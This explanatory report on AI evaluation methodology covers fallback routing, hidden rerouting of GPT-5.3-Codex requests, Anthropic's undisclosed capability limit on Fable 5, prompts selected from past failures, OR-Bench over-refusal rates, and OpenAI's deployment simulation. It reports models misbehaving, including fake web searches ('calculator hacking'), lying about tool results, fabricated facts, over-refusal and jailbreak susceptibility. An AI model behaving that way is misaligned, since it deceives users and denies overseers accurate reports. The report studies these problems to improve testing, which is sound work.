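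Flags are unlikely to be independent, because someone who studies viruses may ask about viruses all day. If 95 sessions had two requests each, none of them flagged, and five sessions had 100 requests each, all flagged, the fallback rate would be 5% of sessions but 72% of requests (500 of 690). Converting one rate into the other requires the length of the sessions and the number of fallbacks in each, and Anthropic's announcement includes neither.

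The type of work affects the fallback rate at least as much as the unit being counted. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a benchmark of realistic work. That is below Anthropic's average for sessions and far below the 35% reported for Agents' Last Exam, which includes scientific fields. A firm using the model for reports and spreadsheets might rarely notice the filters, while a virology laboratory would have received most of its answers from Opus 4.8.

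For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured fallbacks by tokens rather than tasks and reported that the fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens across its index. If the first model completes 92 tasks with 10,000 tokens each and the second completes 8 with 5,000 each, the fallback rate is 8% of tasks but about 4% of tokens, so the lower figure doesn't show that fallbacks had halved since June. The two rates also can't establish whether the filters had become less strict, because the model, the fallback options and the index may all have changed.

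Counting only the flags can underestimate how many answers came from Opus 4.8, the second model. According to UK AISI's documentation, once a conversation has fallen back to that model, the system may send later turns straight to it without a new flag. One flag early in a long task can therefore lead to many answers from Opus 4.8.

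## Rerouting that was hidden, or changed after the test

Testers could calculate blended and strict scores for Fable 5 because Anthropic had announced the fallback and the API marked it. They had less information in three other episodes in 2026. OpenAI switched some users to an older model before its product could notify them. Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with certain requests without marking the affected answers. Two months later it retrained one of Fable 5's filters, so scores from June no longer described what users got in August.

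### GPT-5.3-Codex requests answered by GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model for its coding tool Codex, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, which the company did as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would help attackers work at scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor in which a fast classifier picks out anything about cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model then judges whether it is dangerous. One listed use of the monitor's results is "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model".

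OpenAI therefore disclosed the rerouting on launch day, but a user could easily have missed it. The phrase doesn't name the second model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day for security professionals, warns that the monitors may affect legitimate work but doesn't mention a switch to another model.

A week later, on 12 February, a paying Codex user noticed that the tool had slowed down during the afternoon and felt different. *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, describes how the user turned on detailed logging and found that the server's reply gave its model as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. According to another comment in the thread, the switch happened again on another day, even though the commenter had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

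At that point the product didn't tell users when they had been rerouted. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user passes on what appears to be a company statement that notices were planned. On 16 February, Matin (2026) added a warning to Codex's code that appeared if the server reported a different model from the one the user had requested. The next day's change, recorded in *codex-protocol* (2026), added a separate "model/rerouted" signal for other software built on Codex. Its designers meant the signal to cover future reroutes for other reasons too, such as a capacity shortage, so a tester who finds it in a log can't assume that a safety filter caused the switch.

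For at least 11 days, the only sign that a particular request had been rerouted was the model name in the server's reply. Testers needed to have stored that name to separate the two models' answers afterwards. If they stored only the text, they would have credited GPT-5.2's work to GPT-5.3-Codex.

Some of the flags were mistakes, as OpenAI had expected. On a test set, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. For answers, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. OpenAI had filled the set with borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic. But the system also flagged ordinary users by mistake. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects complaints from developers, including one flagged in April while reorganising a user interface.

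Vaughan, summarising OpenAI's documentation, adds that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account. A test score can then depend on the order of the prompts. Suppose a tester runs 50 security tasks followed by 450 ordinary ones. If the security tasks trigger account-wide rerouting, GPT-5.2 answers all 450 ordinary tasks. If the ordinary tasks come first, GPT-5.3-Codex answers them.

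### The arrangement since then

Nobody can repeat that test in Codex through a ChatGPT subscription, because OpenAI has withdrawn both models there. By 2 June, KenkoGeek (2026) was asking on the company's developer forum for the newer model to be brought back.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a more visible procedure. When a request about cybersecurity or biology needs an extra check, Codex shows a message while the check runs. The user can wait, or may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. If the request fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently switch models "through this control".

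In July, Vaughan (2026) still described automatic rerouting to GPT-5.2, this time from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's page is the better authority on its product, but OpenAI's promise there covers only one control, so a careful tester would still record the model name in every reply.

After an account sends many risky requests, OpenAI may also apply the extra checks to everything that account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or the related model Terra. A tester who has just run a set of hacking prompts might then find that harmless prompts take longer, and might mistake the delay for a property of the model.

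In the API, by contrast, customers can temporarily lose access to the model if their suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Their requests then fail with the error code "cyber_policy". If a customer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access. For customers whose data OpenAI agrees not to retain, a single suspicious request can also fail, sometimes partway through an answer.

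Two testers with different contracts could therefore send the same prompt to the same model, and one could get an answer while the other gets an error. The error code can mean either that a filter judged this prompt suspicious or that OpenAI suspended access because of earlier prompts. Counting errors from suspended access as refusals would inflate the over-refusal rate, much as overload errors inflated Erdem's refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4.

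### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI had already used routing for another purpose. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, users complained that a different model was answering messages they had sent to GPT-4o. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, replied that it switched models for individual messages and would name the active model if asked.

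This routing was meant to get a better answer from the second model, whereas the cybersecurity routing was meant to withhold ability. OpenAI expected the second model's harm rate on these messages (*g* in the general formula) to be lower than the first model's (*v*). If OpenAI was right, a test of GPT-4o alone would overstate the harm that distressed users encountered in ChatGPT.

A tester who knew about the routing could have asked ChatGPT after each message which model was active. But asking this during a conversation about suicide changes the conversation, and possibly the routing of the next message. A tester who asked only at the end would learn about only one message. OpenAI's later promise about silent switching in Codex doesn't help with these conversations, because the control it describes covers only cybersecurity and biology.

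### Fable 5's hidden limit

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, most of its added filters notified users when they switched a request to Opus 4.8. For requests about frontier model development, such as building the software that trains a large model, Anthropic instead chose to have Fable 5 keep answering, but less effectively, without telling the user.

According to the original system card, which Interconnects quotes, Anthropic could do this in three ways: rewrite the prompt before the model read it, use "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or adjust the model with a small amount of extra training. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

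Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. The company's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would also restrain people who ignored the terms. Another argument for hiding such a limit is that people trying to get around the filter can learn from a visible fallback which wordings work, so a developer may have to make the filter broader to compensate.

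Interconnects objected that Anthropic was misleading its users, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". It also suspected a commercial motive, since the limit protected Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier and a fallback as it had for the other subjects. The objection is reasonable even though the limit rarely applied, because a researcher who trains models could not tell whether a poor answer was one of the 0.03%, and so had reason to suspect every poor answer.

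Anthropic relented within two days, announcing that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. The changelog added to the system card on 11 June records the replacement and the removal of a footnote on how the earlier limit affected the model's alignment. Interconnects welcomed the change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

The card's safeguards section now describes only the fallback. The model welfare section still refers to the old method, as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and mentions that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Someone who reads the card today to interpret a test from 9 or 10 June could easily assume the fallback was already in place.

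A tester who read the whole card on launch day would have known that the limit existed and which subjects it covered, but not which answers it had affected. Fable 5 produced those answers, so in the general formula they stayed in *p*, the share that passes to the first model, and even a separated score would have included them.

### Why lower quality is harder to detect than a refusal

A tester can often recognise a block from a single reply, but a weakened answer is harder to identify because good models sometimes give poor answers too. The tester has to show that poor answers have become more frequent, which takes many tasks and a baseline for comparison.

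Suppose a hidden limit lowers a model's success rate on one kind of task from 80% to 70%. A tester needs about 290 tasks of that kind with the limit and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Few benchmarks have 290 tasks on building training software. The tester also needs access to the model without the limit. In June that was Mythos 5, which most outsiders couldn't use.

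When a tester doesn't know which subject to examine, the limit becomes much harder to detect relative to a block. If the limit affects 0.03% of requests and lowers success on them by 10 percentage points, average success over a random sample of traffic falls by 0.003 percentage points, which is too small to detect in practice. If the system blocked the same requests instead, a random sample of 10,000 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one block.

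### Detecting a substituted model from outside

Researchers have developed statistical tests for the related problem of whether a company is serving the model it advertises. For *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts many times to an API and to a reference copy of the model, then measured how much the two sets of answers differed. With about ten answers per prompt, their best test typically detected an altered model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). Alterations included compressing the model's weights and adding a watermark to its text. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

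The method requires a reference copy of the model. Outsiders can get one for Llama, because Meta publishes its weights, but not for Fable 5 or GPT-5.3-Codex. For those models, they can compare new answers with ones they collected earlier, which will reveal a change made since then. This would not have revealed Fable 5's hidden limit, which was there from the first day. Finding a difference also doesn't establish its cause, since a new system prompt or a change in the serving software can alter the answers too.

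Substitution is even harder to detect when it is partial. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined providers that replace the model for only some requests, chosen at random, or that recognise benchmark prompts and answer those with the advertised model. They found that tests based only on text have serious limits against these methods. The probabilities that the model assigns to each token give stronger evidence, but many providers don't release them.

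OpenAI and Anthropic rerouted requests based on their subject, so a test can miss the rerouting simply by not covering the right subjects. A thousand ordinary prompts may trigger no filter, and the tester would correctly conclude that the advertised model answered them, but wouldn't learn which model answers a question on computer viruses. To find out, the tester has to send prompts that are likely to be flagged and, if the suspected second model is available separately, check whether the answers resemble that model's. This might have worked for GPT-5.3-Codex, because GPT-5.2 was a known model.

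A slowdown is weaker evidence of rerouting than a model name in a log. The user who discovered the Codex reroute first noticed that the tool had slowed down, but another user on the developer forum found GPT-5.3-Codex about three times slower than its predecessor and suspected heavy demand on launch day. In the first case, the log showed the reroute because OpenAI's server reported the substitute model's name. The same check on Fable 5 would have found nothing wrong, because Anthropic's limit changed the model's behaviour without replacing the model.

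### The August change to Fable 5's biology filter

In the third episode, Anthropic made the change openly. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it had retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, and that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests across its products. It had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could start using it sooner. For the update, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and trained the classifier on new examples.

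The model kept its name, but a June score that depended on the filter could now be badly out of date. For example, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a strict score of 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, where the filters had apparently flagged about 41% of the questions. If the update removed 85% of those flags, only about 6% of the questions would still be flagged. If Fable 5 then answered all the unflagged questions as accurately as before, its strict score would rise to about 88% with no change in its knowledge of science.

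The real rise was probably smaller. The filters had also flagged chemistry, and the update mainly helped with everyday health questions, clinical work and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. A June result on a virology benchmark may therefore still be roughly right, but a result from the same week on interpreting laboratory results no longer is.

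The fallback model also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by the August announcement, so a blended score from June includes answers from a model that no longer handles those requests. If the fallback model had stayed the same, the blended score would have risen only from about 93% before the update to about 94% after it.

The 85% measures how often the filter intervenes, not how often it misses dangerous prompts. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but that wording doesn't specify a rate. If the share of dangerous prompts the filter missed had risen from 1% to 2%, twice as many would reach Fable 5, yet the total number of fallbacks would barely change. A harm rate measured in June on biology prompts therefore needs to be measured again, even if Anthropic is right that the filter remains sound.

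Nor was August the only time that the system behind the name changed.

| Date in 2026 | What changed in Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with a hidden limit on frontier model development and almost all biology queries blocked |
| 11 June | Visible fallback announced in place of the hidden limit |
| July | Return after a suspension, reportedly with stricter filters for coding and cybersecurity |
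| 7 August | Biology classifier retrained, with Opus 5 now the fallback model |

The July entry has weaker evidence than the others. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a news aggregator's summary, says that export controls had caused the suspension and that one benchmark score was about 10 points lower afterwards than in June. If that is right, the filters for one subject became stricter a few weeks before the filters for another became looser, so a single correction to the June scores would be wrong for both subjects.

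In September, Anthropic changed the scope of the cybersecurity filter again, this time along with a new model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 permits some searching for vulnerabilities that Fable 5 blocked. Testers can at least see from the new name that the old scores may not apply. For Fable 5, readers have to compare the test date with the dates of the filter changes, which they can do only if the tester published the test date.

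## Test prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them

Retraining a filter can make an old score misleading. The choice of prompts can too, even if the model and everything around it stay the same. Developers often build safety tests from conversations in which their earlier models gave bad answers. The harm rate on such a test is far higher than the rate users encounter, and a newer model can score better on it without being safer overall.

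### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

By mid-2025, OpenAI's models had nearly perfect scores on its standard test of requests for forbidden content. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent's answers were acceptable every time in six of the eight categories and at least 98.8% of the time in the other two. A test that every model passes can't show which model is safer, so OpenAI introduced a harder one, the Production Benchmarks. It uses multi-turn conversations in a range of languages, and the score is the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's content policies. On threatening harassment, the agent scored 80.3% and the earlier model o3 scored 67.2%.

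OpenAI said in this card, and again a month later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), that it had designed this set of conversations to be more challenging. It did not explain in either card how it had chosen them. In both, it also described the conversations as "representative of production data", meaning real use of its products, so a reader could conclude that o3 gave a forbidden answer in about a third of real conversations involving harassment.

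In October 2025, OpenAI explained in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that it had built the tests around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and that the error rates did not represent average traffic. It repeated both points in November in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, this time describing the conversations as "representative of challenging examples from production data".

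In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), OpenAI calls its existing set of test prompts "Production Benchmarks with Challenging Prompts" and adds a check on ordinary conversations called "Representative Prompts". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, defines Challenging Prompts as production prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. The longer name is an improvement because the two kinds of prompts give very different rates. On harassment, GPT-5.4's harm rate was 21% on the Challenging Prompts and about 0.06% in the real ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues sampled.

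The November scores cover three successive versions of OpenAI's faster chat model:

| Category | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 92.2% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Harassment | 68.3% | 74.5% | 83.6% |
| Self-harm instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |

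OpenAI picked mental health cases that its models handled badly, so the August model's score of 25.1% doesn't show how often ChatGPT mishandled conversations with people who showed signs of psychosis or mania. The October update probably did bring a large improvement, because OpenAI had worked on it with more than 170 mental health experts, but the size of the improvement is less certain. By the October figures, the harm rate on this test fell by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%, whereas OpenAI estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's choice of prompts may account for some of that difference, although the addendum doesn't explain how OpenAI made its estimate.

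The October and November documents give slightly different scores for the same models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which still includes the Challenging Prompts, warns that the company's policies, graders and test sets change over time. Scores are therefore best compared only within the same table.

Results on these conversations can also move in the opposite direction from results in real use. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 Thinking on emotional reliance, at 78.5% compared with 81.2%, but it did better in an early trial with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. The test conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad answers from past models. They therefore measure how a model behaves after a conversation has already gone wrong, which happens in few real conversations.

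### Selecting on failure, in numbers

Suppose a tester has 10,000 prompts. A model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time on 100 of them and 1% of the time on the other 9,900. If the tester runs each prompt once, we should expect 90 harmful answers from the 100 prompts and 99 from the 9,900, for a total of 189 and a harm rate of 1.9%.

The tester keeps those 189 prompts as a new test and reruns the same model on them. The 90 hard prompts produce about 81 failures, but the 99 easy ones produce only about one, because the model had failed on them by chance. The harm rate on the new test is 82 of 189, or 43%.

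Anyone who took 43% for the model's usual harm rate would overestimate it by a factor of 23. The model didn't change between the two runs, yet its failure rate on these prompts fell from 100% to 43%, which could be mistaken for a great improvement. Statisticians call this kind of drop regression to the mean.

Stricter selection reduces the false improvement but makes the measured harm rate even less realistic. If the tester keeps only the prompts on which the model failed in both of two runs, about 82 remain, nearly all of them hard. In a third run, the model fails on 89% of these. The false improvement is 11 points instead of 57, but the measured harm rate is 47 times the true one.

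A better remedy is to run the old model again on the finished test and use that result as the baseline. OpenAI did this with the August model, so its mental health score can serve as a baseline. An unchanged model then scores about 43% both times and shows no false improvement.

### Failures that only the new model has

Even with a fresh baseline, the test can favour a new model. Suppose the new model is as unsafe as the old one, but its 100 hard prompts are different. The 189 prompts in the test include nearly all of the old model's hard prompts and, on average, only one of the new model's. The new model therefore fails on about three of the 189, or 1.5%, while the old model fails on 43%, even though both have a harm rate of 1.9% over the full 10,000 prompts.

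Real models from one developer share many weaknesses, so the distortion is usually smaller than this. But the developer has probably also worked on the failures it collected, which raises the new model's score further.

Prompts collected from earlier models' failures would probably have missed a fault in GPT-5.1 that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Earlier models hadn't done this, so nobody would have had a reason to save the prompts that triggered it. The Challenging Prompts also cover only forbidden content, so their graders weren't looking for this kind of deception.

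A category's failure rate on these prompts can stay at zero while its failure rate in real conversations rises. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 failed on any of the extremism prompts, yet the rate of forbidden extremist content in real conversations rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers.

Tests of jailbreaks have the same weakness if the attacks are fixed in advance. For one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used prompts from attacker models it had instructed to jailbreak its past models. OpenAI acknowledges that the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected for that reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. This helps show that Astra didn't merely learn to resist familiar attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

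In OpenAI's other jailbreak test, the attacker reads each answer and adjusts its next attempt. This test is fairer because every model faces attacks fitted to its own weaknesses. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test, which is stronger evidence that it is harder to jailbreak.

### Why testers still use hard prompts

Random samples are very inefficient for studying rare harms. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers about self-harm in 4 of every 100,000 conversations, and a new version halves that rate. A tester would need about 1.2 million ordinary conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the old version fails on 40% of a set of hard prompts and the new one on 20%, about 80 prompts are enough. When a single failure could contribute to a death, it makes sense to test the worst cases even if testers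 learn little about how often they occur.

Hard prompts also help developers find faults. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports statistically significant drops from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant in the scores for gore (86.7% to 70.3%) and sexual content (85.7% to 80.6%). A test built from older models' failures tends to favour the newer model, so a drop is stronger evidence of a real change than a rise of the same size.

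These scores don't measure how often users receive such content, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and ran them on the model alone, without the additional protection against graphic erotic content that it uses in ChatGPT. An evaluator who corrected for only one of these differences would still overestimate how often users see it.

For the same card, OpenAI measured factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong. Although users, not OpenAI, selected these conversations, the consequence is the same, and OpenAI cautions that the results don't reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use.

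### OR-Bench and over-refusal

Selecting on failure inflates over-refusal rates in the same way. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* to collect harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, because random samples of ordinary prompts contain very few. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and turn each into five milder ones. One example they gave it to imitate rewrote a question about breaking into a house as a question from somebody who had lost their keys. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe, and about 80,000 prompts passed.

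Because newer models refused few of these prompts, Cui and colleagues also made a harder subset of about 1,000. They sampled it from prompts that at least three of a group of large models had refused, and they name six large models. If those six made up the whole group, this selection rule guarantees that they refuse at least 50% of the subset on average, however rarely they refuse ordinary requests. The actual average was 62%.

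| Model | Among the six named | Refused, full set | Refused, hard subset | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 2.2% | 37.7% | 17 |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 16.5% | 87.4% | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | No | 34.7% | 57.4% | 1.7 |

On the full set, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo refused nearly four times as often as Claude 3 Opus, but on the hard subset it refused far less often. The two sizes of Llama 2 also rank in the opposite order on the subset, and Cui and colleagues suggest that the way the subset was built may be the cause. They call the results on the hard subset "amplified" and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. Even the full set consists of prompts that Mixtral generated to provoke refusals, so Claude 3 Opus would presumably have refused far fewer than 9% of its users'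 ordinary harmless requests.

Chance matters less here than in the 10,000-prompt example. Cui and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so most of the refusals would recur in a second run. The bias comes mainly from using particular models' refusals to choose the subset.

The ratios also show why no fixed correction can turn a score on hard prompts into a realistic rate. OpenAI's test for gender bias uses more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as normal traffic, so it divides the score by ten. Dividing by ten may be roughly right for some models, but on OR-Bench the corresponding divisor ranges from 1.7 to 17 across models.

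Selecting prompts that models refuse can also select mislabelled ones, since other models are likely to refuse a harmful prompt that the three voting models missed. This seems to be a minor problem in OR-Bench. Two experts checked 1,319 hard prompts and flagged 38, most of which turned out to be difficult but not unsafe.

Cui and colleagues presented the benchmark and results for 32 models at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They used the hard subset partly to measure the side effects of safety measures. When they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a system prompt telling it to be helpful and safe, its refusal rate on these harmless prompts rose by about 55 percentage points. The subset suits this purpose well because the test compares two configurations of one model on the same prompts.

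They also used the subset to compare generations of models, where the results are harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8% of the hard prompts, less than half as many as Claude 3 Opus, but Opus's refusals had helped determine the subset and Sonnet's had not. For a model released in 2026, a low refusal rate would show that it answers the kinds of harmless requests that models refused in early 2024. The model could still refuse other harmless requests, such as the specialist biology questions that Fable 5's filters flagged.

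## Estimating harm rates from samples of real conversations

To estimate how often users will get a bad answer, a developer needs ordinary conversations rather than hard prompts. Before release, the developer has no such conversations with the new model. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed reusing conversations that people had with the previous model, a method they call deployment simulation.

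### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent traffic and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next answer in a setting that imitates the real product. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Next, graders check each answer against a fixed list of behaviours, and the share of answers that show a behaviour is its forecast rate. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the new model's real answers and compares the two rates.

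Suppose someone sent GPT-5.2 six messages about a tax form, and the fourth is in the sample. GPT-5.4 reads the first four messages and GPT-5.2's first three answers, then writes its own answer to the fourth message. The grader might check whether GPT-5.4 falsely claims that it searched the web. If 20 of 100,000 answers generated this way contain that false claim, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

This is an estimate of prevalence among answers, not among people. Someone who gets 20 answers a day receives about 7,300 a year. If 10 in every 100,000 answers are bad, and each answer is independent of the others, that person has about an even chance of getting at least one bad answer in a year.

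The simulation stops after one answer, so it can't show how users would react to the new model or how the conversation would continue. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Replayed conversations also look real to the model, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

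### How the forecasts turned out

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved harmful content or conduct, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as making up a tool's results.

The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It reports the April forecasts, which were blind to the outcomes but made when the model was already in use.

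Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted in 12 of 13 cases (92%) whether the behaviour would become more or less common. Predictions based on the Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI had collected from earlier models' failures, were right in 7 of the same 13 cases (54%).

The simulation did better than the Challenging Prompts, but the comparison rests on only 13 cases. Three of the six misses for the Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. The simulation got all four right, and the Challenging Prompts got two.

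For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times, both little better than chance. The 92% applies only to large changes, but the summary at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives it as the accuracy for "error trends" in general. The article mentions the restriction further down.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or about 7. The results for GPT-5.4 include some very good forecasts and some very bad ones:

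| Behaviour (per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the fake web searches that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was 21 times too low. According to a retrospective check, the automated audit would have discovered the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. Discovering a behaviour takes only a few examples, but forecasting its rate requires the simulation to trigger it as often as real use does.

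### Against the previous model's rate

A developer can also make a forecast with no extra work by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than this forecast, but overall it was not. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

Their score measures how improbable a forecast makes the observed result. If *K* of *N* real answers show a behaviour and the forecast rate is *p*, then:

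loss = −[*K* × log(*p*) + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower loss is better. Because the formula counts every bad answer, a moderate miss on a common behaviour can add more to the loss than a huge miss on a rare one. The forecast for fabricated facts was only 2.5 times too low, but it added more to the total loss, relative to the old rate, than the forecast for calculator hacking did. The simulation would have had the better average if the team had not tracked fabricated facts, and would have lost by far more if the team had not tracked lying about tools. With 20 behaviours, the overall result depends heavily on which ones are on the list.

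Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the behaviours that matter most, those whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for 8 of these 11 behaviours, and for 3 of the other 9. That is encouraging, but the split favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group and by less for every behaviour in the second. Developers also can't use the split before release, because nobody knows yet which rates will change that much.

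The simulation also did better than rate estimates based on the Challenging Prompts for 6 of the 9 behaviours where both were available. The team made those estimates by fitting a curve relating each behaviour's earlier test scores to its real rates. The advantage was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat it as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a typing error in the old rate for fabricated facts (74 instead of 267.7) that had made the simulation look better. Both corrections made the results less favourable to the method the team was proposing.

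### Errors from the test environment and from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people bring different conversations to the new model than to the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on real conversations people had had with it.

The second simulation uses the right conversations, so any gap between its rate and the real rate comes from the environment. The gap between the two simulations comes from the conversations, since everything else is the same. Suppose the original forecast is 4 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 5 and the real rate is 20. The conversations then account for a factor of 1.25 and the environment for a factor of 4, which multiply to the full error, a factor of 5. If one error raises the forecast and the other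 lowers it, they partly cancel, so the forecast can be close to the real rate even when both errors are large.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was that it ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should be better, but the study doesn't include a release forecast made with the repaired system.

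The conversations also change while a model is in use. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so what users asked doesn't explain all of the variation. The team sampled from a longer period, but the variation is still a reason to sample from the most recent weeks.

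Tools are harder to simulate than chat. A coding agent may edit files or send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, another model simulated the tools' responses. A judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

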